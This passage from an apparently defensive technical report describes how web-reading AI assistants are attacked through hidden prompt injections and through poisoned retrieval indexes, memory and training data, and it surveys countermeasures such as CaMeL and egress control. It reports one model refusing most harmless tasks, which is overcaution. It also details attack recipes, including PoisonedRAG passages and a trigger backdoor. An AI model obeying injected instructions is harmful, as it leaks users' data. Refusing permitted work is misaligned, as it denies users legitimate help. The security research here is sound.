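### Removing hidden text or keeping the page's structure

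Deleting hidden text is an obvious first step, because most injections in the Common Crawl scan were invisible to human visitors. To find hidden text reliably, software has to render the page as a browser would and compare each piece of text with its background, since a style sheet or script may set the text's colour and position. Deletion can also remove information that customers want, such as the delivery times and specifications that many manufacturers put in tabs that open on a click. And a pump maker that hides instructions in white text can move them to the visible small print if the white text is filtered out.

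The models that Khodayari and Acharya tested obeyed injections less often when they received a page's markup instead of plain text, but they also failed to answer more often. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that plain text discards information about what each element can do. In a browser, a link can open a page and a heading can do nothing, regardless of their wording. Once software has flattened the page, an advertisement and the checkout button are both just text, and the advertisement's wording can persuade an agent to press the button.

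Iqbal's system, INTACT, records who created or changed each element of a page and shows the model one element at a time. Ordinary code rejects any action that the element could not perform in a browser, and asks the user before acting on content from a third party. On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower.

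These results don't cover the pump maker's own page, because INTACT assumes that the site's owner is honest and guards against third parties such as advertisers and embedded services. In the Common Crawl scan, site operators had planted about four-fifths of the injections. The example company can still use part of the idea by storing, for each passage, whether the text was visible and whether the site's owner, a commenter or an advertiser wrote it. The controls on actions need that information.

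### Marking untrusted text and training models to resist it

The service can also tell the model which text came from untrusted sources. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to mark this text: putting delimiters around it, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding it. The system prompt then tells the model to treat the marked text purely as data. The paper reports a large drop in successful attacks across several tasks and models.

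Google's experience suggests that the drop comes mainly from breaking up known trigger words, which is useful but doesn't teach a model to respect a boundary. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. It worked mainly because the markers split the attack's words into unfamiliar tokens, while the model could still summarise the email. The Gemini team therefore expected the method to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

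In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and eleven other published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some of the defences target jailbreaks and the rest target prompt injection. The attacks came from automated methods that revise an attack after each failure, and from a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but in these tests most failed more than 90% of the time.

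The test of spotlighting used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with injections planted in the data. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wordings succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text was no better as a defense.

Training a model on examples of injections had the same weakness. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues think such training teaches a model to resist the attacks it has seen and similar ones, as happened earlier with image classifiers.

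The conditions favoured the attackers because Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and picked a promising attack for each defence. They warn against using these percentages to compare defences. A pump maker's marketing department would probably succeed less often. But anyone with an account on the example service can also revise an attack after each failure, so the near-zero rates from fixed tests don't show how often a determined supplier could succeed.

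### Filters and the base-rate problem

A detection filter is usually a small, separate model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the main model reads it. Its usefulness depends heavily on how rare injections are. Let *r* be the share of pages with an injection, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of clean pages that it flags by mistake. The chance that an alert is right is

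*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

If 8 pages per million are bad, as estimated earlier, and the filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of clean pages, it flags 7.92 bad pages and about 10,000 clean ones in every million. Only about one alert in 1,260 is correct. If the example company's staff spent two minutes on each alert (an invented figure), they would work more than 330 hours a month to find eight bad pages, most of them pranks. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0008%.

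This is a good reason not to send the alerts to people, but the filter may still be worth running. If software leaves flagged pages out of the index, the company loses about 1% of its pages but spends no staff time on alerts. That may be acceptable, provided the false alarms aren't concentrated on important pages. They might be, because pump installation manuals consist largely of commands.

The same filter works better at a later point, where attacks make up a larger share of what it checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant proposes 2,000 emails to new recipients each month and an injection caused one of them. If the filter's error rates stay the same, about one alert in 21 is correct, and staff have only about 20 false alarms to check each month.

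All this assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the filter. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, their automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which the example company doesn't have to reveal. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block real notes. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

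MELON, a defense tested in the same study, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the data, so MELON reports an injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about this design, and 95% when they did.

Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. This is right for targeted attacks but too harsh for generic ones. A few dozen templates produced nearly all the injections in the Common Crawl scan, so a simple filter would remove most of them. Nasr and colleagues also recommend filters for this limited purpose. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

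### What current models resist

The developers of the leading models train them to resist injection and surround them with safeguards. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results for its Claude models. The table combines Anthropic's own figures with press accounts of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The press accounts are from VentureBeat, TechFeed and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

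| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser; adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment; 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface; one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
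| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface; 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding; one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser; professional testers in 129 environments | About 31% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | Browser; 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces; 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after fifteen | TechFeed |

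A model can be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. The browser rows matter most for a web-reading service, and their results improved sharply in 2026. The last row shows a mixed benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The attack success rate on that benchmark after fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

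The zero in the browser test applies to Anthropic's own software, so an assistant that reaches the model through an API may not have the same protection. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample, the true rate could be about 2%. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* found that the earlier GPT-5.6 showed clear progress against direct injection, but its safety from indirect injection still depended on permissions and controls around the model.

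Defences look weaker in public competitions than on fixed benchmarks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale adaptive testing in which attackers broke every frontier model they tried. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases against a selected set of defences, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

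Resistance to injection can also make a model less useful. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no injection. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so the refusals may be rarer in ordinary use.

### Dropping privileges to the least trusted source

Even the best models sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, so the design has to limit what a stranger could gain. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". Strangers on the web have no right to send email from a customer's account, so a model that has read a stranger's page should not have that right either. The rule is an application of least privilege, the principle of giving each component only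 the data and actions its current task needs. In this case, the component is a model whose needs and risks change with every page it reads.

*SPA* (2026) makes the rule precise by giving each text two labels, one for how far the service can trust it and one for how secret it is. The model's output inherits the restrictions on its inputs. A summary based on a customer's contract and a pump maker's web page is therefore as untrustworthy as the page and as confidential as the contract. The service must not let the summary trigger an action, and must not send it to an outsider. Running the summary through another model doesn't remove either label, even if the result looks harmless.

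The assistant also has to keep the labels when it saves text to memory. Otherwise, it could save a note based on the pump maker's page and, in a session next month, treat that note as the customer's own preference, giving the pump maker privileges it didn't have before.

A good reputation is no reason to give a site more privileges. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company said it would stop. An operator that exempted well-known companies from its rules would have exposed its agents to those prompts.

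### Separating planning from reading

An assistant that lost all its privileges after reading one page couldn't do much. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern as a way around this. It uses a privileged model that plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's output only as named placeholders, and ordinary software fills in their contents when a tool needs them.

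Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in this pattern. A web page can't change the planned steps, but it can change the values that pass through them. If the plan is to find an address on a supplier's page and send a document there, the page can give an attacker's address instead. Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison explains the mechanism, which would work as follows if a customer of the example service asked for a quotation from a supplier.

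1. The planning model sees the customer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the supplier's page, find the sales address, send the request for a quotation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the page to the reading model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
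4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value, recording its source and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the address carries the label of a stranger's page.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. It sends the message if the customer already trusts the address, and otherwise refuses or asks the customer.

CaMeL's developers say it effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark, though not prompt injection in general. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections succeeded in their tests. In one, the user had asked the assistant to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, which the developers consider outside CaMeL's purpose. In the other, the assistant only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but the benchmark's automatic scoring counted the quotation as an attack.

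Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop CaMeL, later extended AgentDojo to systems in which several agents work together, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have worked.

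On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that require many steps, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. An operator who relied on tests with fixed attacks would therefore conclude that CaMeL sacrifices many completed tasks for almost no extra security on a model like GPT-5.5. The case for using CaMeL with such models depends on the attacks that those tests leave out.

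*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL, with more extreme results. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, but saw almost no successful attacks. This is probably because their attacks tried to add new steps, which a fixed plan prevents, while most of the 141 corrupted data inside permitted steps, which only policies can stop. A security figure for CaMeL therefore means little unless the tester says which policies were on. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes a substantial delay to writing the program, repairing its errors and calling the second model.

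The protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the example company used a research agent and a separate email agent, and the first put a summary of the pump maker's page into its instructions to the second. The email agent's planner would then treat the page's text as if the customer had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that sent job applicants' details to an outside address. They fixed it by making agents pass instructions and data in separate fields, which reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none but lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

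### Simpler patterns for narrower tasks

Many requests don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, and ask instead which limited agents are safe and still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees. The uses in the third column are invented.

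| Pattern | How it works | Use in the example service | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The help desk model sends a link to the right settings page | Little, since no untrusted result returns to the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading | Summarise a page and email it to a named colleague | Change the text of the email |
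| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Extract a delivery time from each of fifty pages | Falsify the answer for its own page |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Find a contact on a supplier's page | Supply a false contact |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models, as in CaMeL | Compare offers and request quotations | Change values, unless policies stop it |
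| Context minimisation | The service removes the user's words once they have served their purpose | Turn a question into a database search, then answer from the results alone | Influence the search, though not the wording of the answer |

Map-reduce suits the example company best, because most of its customers want the same few facts about many suppliers. Its safety depends on restricting each answer to a format that can't hold an instruction, such as a number of weeks. A "comments" field would pass an injected instruction to the next model.

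### Egress control

Egress control means rules outside the model that limit where the service can send data. They work even if every other defence has failed, because an attacker who wants a price list needs a way to receive it. Data can leave by email, in a search query, or in any web address that the service requests, as with the summariser's images.

The example company could therefore allow email only to recipients that the customer has approved, let the assistant fetch only addresses that the search or the crawler supplied, and show answers without loading outside images. It should also block network access for tools that don't need it. *SPA* runs each tool either within the agent's own process or in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit. TechRepublic advises operators to have application code check every tool call against what the user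 is authorised to do. None of these measures depends on a model's judgement, so text on a web page cannot override them.

An attacker can get around a list of approved destinations if it includes a website where anyone can post. The attacker can have the assistant publish the data there and then read it like any other visitor. Where possible, operators should approve specific accounts and mailboxes rather than whole domains.

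### Human approval and late alerts

Some actions are useful enough to allow but dangerous enough that a person should approve them first. TechRepublic lists payments, the use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. But people who see many approval requests stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. Willison adds that experts also make mistakes when tired, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

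The example company expected injection to cost only €15,000 a year if customers had to approve new recipients. But if tired customers approved half of the malicious emails, half of the successful injections would cost the full €800,000. The expected loss would then be €127,500 a year, and prompt injection would again rank above data poisoning. The figures are invented, but they show that the value of the control depends mostly on how carefully people read what they approve.

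The company can help by asking for approval rarely and by showing customers what they are approving. A message such as "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the customer almost no information. A better one shows the recipient, the exact text, any confidential document the text draws on and the page that supplied the address. Provenance also helps the company decide when to ask. Iqbal's system, for example, requests consent only for the riskiest steps, such as those on third-party elements.

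Approval also has to come before the action. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described an attack on Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their email. Researchers at the security company Salt Labs first emailed a hidden instruction to a Gmail account. Manus reported it as malicious, but the researchers concluded that the agent had been trying to carry it out until a security mechanism interrupted it. They then sent harmless code disguised in a rarely used way. Manus decoded the code, ran it on its server, and only afterwards told the owner that something was wrong. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

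The alert was accurate and would have helped an investigation, but it could not have prevented the damage if the code had been harmful. To prevent damage, a service has to hold the action until the check is complete, and it should not run code from an email at all. Monitoring can still catch an attack early. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

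### One malicious page with and without the controls

Suppose the pump maker's page contains an instruction, in white text and again in the small print, for the assistant to email out the customer's contract price. The customer again asks which makers deliver within six weeks and charge less than the current contract. The table shows how the service handles the page at each step if the model obeys the instruction.

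| Stage | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Both copies of the order become ordinary text | Software removes the white letters, but the small print remains |
| Storage | The passage enters the index with no record of its author | The passage carries a label: public, written by the site's owner |
| Planning | The model reads the question, the contract and the page together, then chooses the next step | The planning model sees only the question and writes a program with no email step |
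| Reading | The model follows the order on the page | A reading model sees this page alone, without the contract or any tools, and returns a price and a number of weeks |
| Action | The assistant emails the contract price | The program compares the numbers |
| Answer | The customer sees a normal comparison and suspects nothing | The customer sees a comparison with a source for each figure |

In the protected version, the injection can still make the reading model report a delivery time of two weeks when the true time is ten. The pump maker could do the same without an injection by printing a false delivery time, so the separation makes the attack no more harmful than ordinary false advertising.

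The case becomes harder if the customer also wants the assistant to email every cheaper supplier for a quotation. A policy can keep the contract price out of the emails, but any supplier that receives one can infer that its listed price is below the contract price. A patient supplier could work out the figure by changing its listed price from week to week. Strict labels would catch this because the choice of recipients depends on a confidential number, and the interpreter would need the customer's approval before sending the emails. The customer may well find that request for approval puzzling, and such requests make policies annoying.

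### The cost to open-ended browsing

Critics can object that strict separation removes what makes a browsing agent useful. A person investigating why a pump keeps failing might read about a faulty seal, look up the seal's maker and find a recall notice with instructions for owners. Each step depends on the page before it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, acknowledge a fundamental limit where the untrusted data itself specifies the actions the task needs.

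In one of the new runs of CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user told the planning model to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The model wrote a program that translated each instruction into a tool call. The program did what the user wanted, but without policy checks it would also carry out any instructions an attacker added to the file. Any design that follows instructions from an untrusted source has this risk.

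Most browsing leaves more room than that, and researchers have tried several ways to use it. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The approach kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. It is also vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice can lead the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for real ones.

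Other designs let the plan change as the work proceeds. Foerster and colleagues describe FIDES, which plans one action at a time while hiding the contents of tool results from the planner. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists FIDES among Microsoft's layered defences, along with spotlighting and detection. *DRIFT* (2025) adapts its rules during the task. On AgentDojo without attacks, the share of tasks completed went from 70.9% to 71.6% for GPT-4o and from 78.3% to 73.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when DRIFT was added. These changes are small, but both models date from 2024 and AgentDojo's tasks are more predictable than the open web.

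For the example company, the most practical approach is to let the assistant browse freely in a session with no access to confidential documents, email or memory. The assistant can then follow any links it finds, and an injection can only corrupt its findings or waste time. The service labels the findings as untrusted and passes them, in fixed fields, to a planned program that compares them with the contract.

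This doesn't work when private facts have to guide the search. A customer may want a replacement for a part that appears only in a draft tender, and the assistant can't look for it without telling a search engine what the part is. The company can either ask the customer to approve the search terms first or decline such requests.

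## Keeping poisoned data out of the index, the memory and the training set

The controls on injected instructions do not protect against a pump maker that publishes a false delivery time. The page contains no command, and the assistant is doing its job when it repeats the figure to a customer who asked for the delivery time.

Natanzi and Tang point out that the consequences of a poisoning attempt depend on where the content ends up. The example service has three stores that strangers can reach, and each needs a different plan.

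| Store | How a stranger gets content in | How long the effect lasts | How the company removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | Publishes or edits a page that the crawler fetches | Until the service deletes or refreshes the passage | Delete the passage and its embedding |
| Memory | Gets a sentence into a session, and the assistant saves it | Through all later sessions that load the note | Delete the note, its copies and anything the assistant derived from it |
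| Training set | Publishes a page or files a support ticket before the company collects the data | As long as the company uses the model | Retrain from an earlier version without the bad data |

### Two conditions for poisoning the index

Most research on poisoned indexes builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). For the attack to work, the retriever must return a planted passage for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The attacker can add passages to the index but can't read the index or send questions to the model.

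Each planted passage has two parts. The first is the target question, copied word for word because no other text resembles it more closely. The second is about thirty words, written by a language model, that support the false answer. The attacker gives this second part to a model as its only source and requests a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. On average, one to three requests per passage were enough.

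Poisoned passages worked best when they contained both the question and text supporting the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. The retriever always returned passages that contained only the question, but these produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Supporting text alone succeeded 69% of the time, and the two together 97%. On the same dataset, passages that ordered the model to give the false answer succeeded 62% of the time, less often than supporting text alone.

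The main experiment used three datasets with between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts each. With five planted passages per question, the model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions. But the retriever returned only five passages at a time, so the model usually read almost nothing except planted text. The rates were lower when Zou and colleagues mixed planted and clean passages:

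| Planted passages among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row better reflects the conditions of a web-reading service, where a rival's page normally competes with honest ones. A success rate near one half is still high for a single page. The tested models are several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a current service would perform.

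The attack is also hard to notice by tracking average accuracy. In a test with 1,000 other questions, the planted passages changed none of the answers.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the customer's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. A test for unnatural text failed because a language model had written the planted passages fluently. When the system retrieved fifty passages instead of five, the planted ones made up a tenth of what the model read, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

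### From five planted passages to one

Later attacks need only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a passage that contains the question, attributes the correct answer to many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data confirm a false answer. Accurate passages then seem to support the attacker's claim, because they match the description of outdated sources.

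This wording suits purchasing information unusually well because delivery times change, and honest manufacturers do write sentences like "older catalogues still list ten weeks". A filter that removed such sentences would also remove the updates customers most need.

Another attack, *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), tries to persuade the model by naming the correct answer and giving a reason to reject it, in at most 100 words. The paper compares it with four earlier single-document attacks on eight models. It was the most effective on one small model, Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some of the other models. The paper counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, which may overstate the results because a model that mentions the false answer in order to reject it would also count as fooled. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports that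 a single document can also work on questions that require several linked facts, by imitating a chain of evidence.

Preprocessing makes these attacks harder against a real service. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems don't index documents verbatim, and that earlier attacks work only when a document escapes preprocessing, for instance because it is short. If the example service splits a page between the copied question and the false claim, perhaps neither half will meet both conditions. An attacker can respond by writing a short page, and *Confundo* presents an attack built to survive preprocessing.

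Retrieving clean passages alongside poisoned ones helps too, though researchers disagree about how much. *ADMIT* (2025) says ordinary poisoning is easy to mitigate when the retriever also returns clean passages, but reports high success rates for its own attack on fact-checking systems that retrieve such passages. The choice of model also matters. *Architecture Matters* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which poisoned texts also worked against more advanced retrieval systems, but systems built on Claude models resisted them markedly better than others.

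### Polluted pages in live search results

A researcher who adds a passage directly to a database skips the attacker's hardest task, getting a page into the search results. Commercial operators have learned to do that task. On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed firms that post fake reviews across the web. According to *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026), these firms could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours.

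To measure the effect without polluting the web, Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, and asked twelve models for recommendations. When one altered page ranked first, models recommended the fake brand in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. When the same page ranked lower, the rate was only 1% to 4%. When the top three pages all named the fake brand, it was 13.3% to 73.8%.

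The attack was least effective where the models had already learned the real brands in training. With three altered pages, the fake brand appeared in 22.8% of answers about phones and computers and 81.7% of answers about restaurants. Hydraulic pumps from small manufacturers are probably closer to restaurants in this respect, which would make the example company more vulnerable.

More than half of the pages ranked first in the search results were forums, question sites and blogs that anyone with an account could add to, about twice the share at any other rank. A search engine ranks such a page partly on the reputation of its host, even though a stranger wrote the text.

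*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) separates whether a research agent finds a poisoned page from whether it believes the page. The test added about 13 words to search-result excerpts from user-written pages, then ran agents on related questions. One agent, Co-STORM, took in the planted text every time the search returned the targeted page. The search returned that page for 60.6% of queries, and 30.7% of the final outputs mentioned the planted content. Finding the page mattered far more than believing it, so a defence at the point where pages enter may achieve more than a warning to the model.

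### One visit that changes later sessions

A passage planted in the index affects a customer only when the retriever returns it, but some systems load certain memory notes into every session.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, traces one such note in Letta, software that gives agents a long-term memory. In the first session, the agent saved an injected email instruction in both an archive and a core block, which Letta always shows to the model. The core block was still at the top of the agent's memory before session 20, so an operator who had cleaned only the archive would have missed it.

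*MemoryDojo* also describes a less direct route in another memory system, Memora. A search returned twelve facts but not the poisoned episode. Memora then added seven episodes linked to those facts, including the poisoned one. A check on the search results alone would have missed the poisoned episode, so the example company has to check the text that reaches the model.

Businesses already try to plant such notes. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (February 2026), Microsoft's security researchers call this practice AI recommendation poisoning. A website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over sixty days, the researchers found more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

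Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants saved the note or later changed a recommendation. But the method is cheap, and ordinary businesses are using it. If a purchasing manager clicked such a button on a pump maker's site, the assistant might favour that maker for months, and the manager would have no reason to connect the advice with the click.

### Poisoning a training set through the web

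Poisoned training data is the hardest to remove because its effect is spread across the model's parameters. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could insert such data cheaply, and described two ways to do it.

One attack exploits the delay between choosing data and downloading it. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and every developer who uses such a list downloads the images afresh. Some of the listed domains expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from the old addresses, which are still on the list. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

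The other attack exploits the predictable timing of snapshots. Many developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert malicious edits quickly, but an attacker who knows when an article will be copied can edit it just before then, so the snapshot keeps the edit even after the live article is corrected. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way. Zou and colleagues cite this estimate as evidence that an attacker could also get malicious text into an index built from Wikipedia.

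Whether 0.01% is a lot depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives experimental evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant. Researchers had often assumed instead that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger training sets safer.

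"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch, with proportionately more data for the larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 did at every size tested, although the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

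Gibberish is easy to measure, but it is also among the simplest behaviours to teach, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend a certain pump, write insecure code or abandon its safety rules. It also doesn't show whether the number stays the same for models far larger than 13 billion parameters, or whether the backdoor would survive all the later training that commercial models receive. The attacker must still get the documents past the developer's selection process.

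The example company should still judge its risk by the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning is how support tickets could affect the small model. If the company trained on 40,000 tickets (an invented number), 250 poisoned tickets would be 0.6% of them, and one customer with a script could file that many in an afternoon.

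### Provenance records and source tiers

Research on this problem helps attackers more than defenders. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers and found that 28.4% of the security literature it classified concerned poisoning attacks, compared with 14.9% for general defence frameworks. Most of the useful defences come from ordinary data management, starting with provenance.

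The example service should record each passage's address, fetch time and crawl batch, a hash of its text, and who could have written it. Without this record, the company can't tell whether twelve pages about a recall come from twelve publishers or one, or find the other pages of a publisher it has caught lying. The record takes little storage, but it doesn't show whether a passage is true.

Source tiers use the record to set how much weight a passage gets. Ranking websites by reputation, the obvious way to do this, helps only modestly. When Luo and Chen re-ranked results by credibility, every model improved, but only a sixth of the fake recommendations disappeared. Asking the models to be sceptical raised the rate of fake recommendations from the closed-source models by 24 percentage points on average.

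A tier works better if it depends on both who controls the text and what the text is about. A pump maker's own site is a good source for its list price but a poor one for a competitor's faults. The example company could accept a recall notice only from the maker concerned or a regulator, and treat every other mention as a rumour to check. This rule would stop the rival with a dozen pages about an invented recall, however well those pages rank. But it would also delay a warning from an engineer who found a real fault and posted about it on a forum.

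The rule does not protect against a maker that lies about its own delivery times. It can also fail when a domain changes owner. If a bankrupt manufacturer's domain expires and a competitor buys it, the provenance record will still show the manufacturer's years of good behaviour. The service should therefore monitor domain registrations and move a site to the lowest tier when its registration changes.

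### Content hashes and delayed ingestion

A content hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. Comparing hashes shows whether two copies are the same, which helps only in some cases.

Hashes work well against attacks that use expired domains. If the maker of a dataset publishes a hash with each address, a developer can discard any file that no longer matches. This also discards some harmless files, because websites resize images and correct typing errors. The example company can avoid the problem by training on the exact copy it reviewed and never fetching the page again.

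Hashes can also reveal tampering inside the service. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) attach a keyed hash to each public entry in the index, computed from the text and its embedding. Someone who changes the entry without the key can't produce a matching hash. The system treats a mismatch as tampering and rolls the entry back. Their proofs assume that the keys stay in protected hardware. The method shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the administrator approved it, so a false delivery time that the crawler stored faithfully will pass every check.

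Comparing hashes does not find planted text. When Zou and colleagues deleted all passages with identical hashes, the attack succeeded exactly as often as before, because the language model that wrote the planted passages had worded each one differently.

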